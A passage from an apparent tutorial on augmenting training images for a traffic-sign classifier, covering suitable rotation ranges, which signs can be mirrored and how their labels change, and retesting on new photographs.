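A range of 15° is safe for both. "Ahead only" could have a range of 30°, since its nearest neighbour is 90° away. But if the training set includes strongly tilted pictures of only some signs, the network may learn to treat a strong tilt as evidence for those signs. Perin and Deny's experiments also suggest that rotating only some classes doesn't prepare a network for rotated images of the others. If signs rarely lean by more than 20° in use, 15° for every class is the simpler choice.

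**Must the label change too?** Rotating a sign by up to 15° doesn't change its label, but flips need a rule for each class. The developer can flip "priority road", "no entry" and "ahead only" without changing their labels, and can flip the other arrow signs if left and right are swapped in theirs. Flipping "keep right" signs would also supply extra examples of "keep left", which may be rare in a country that drives on the right. Speed limit signs should not be flipped because their mirrored digits match no real sign.

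The developer then retrains the network with these settings and repeats the comparison for each class on new photographs. Some of the photographs should show signs that were actually leaning when photographed.
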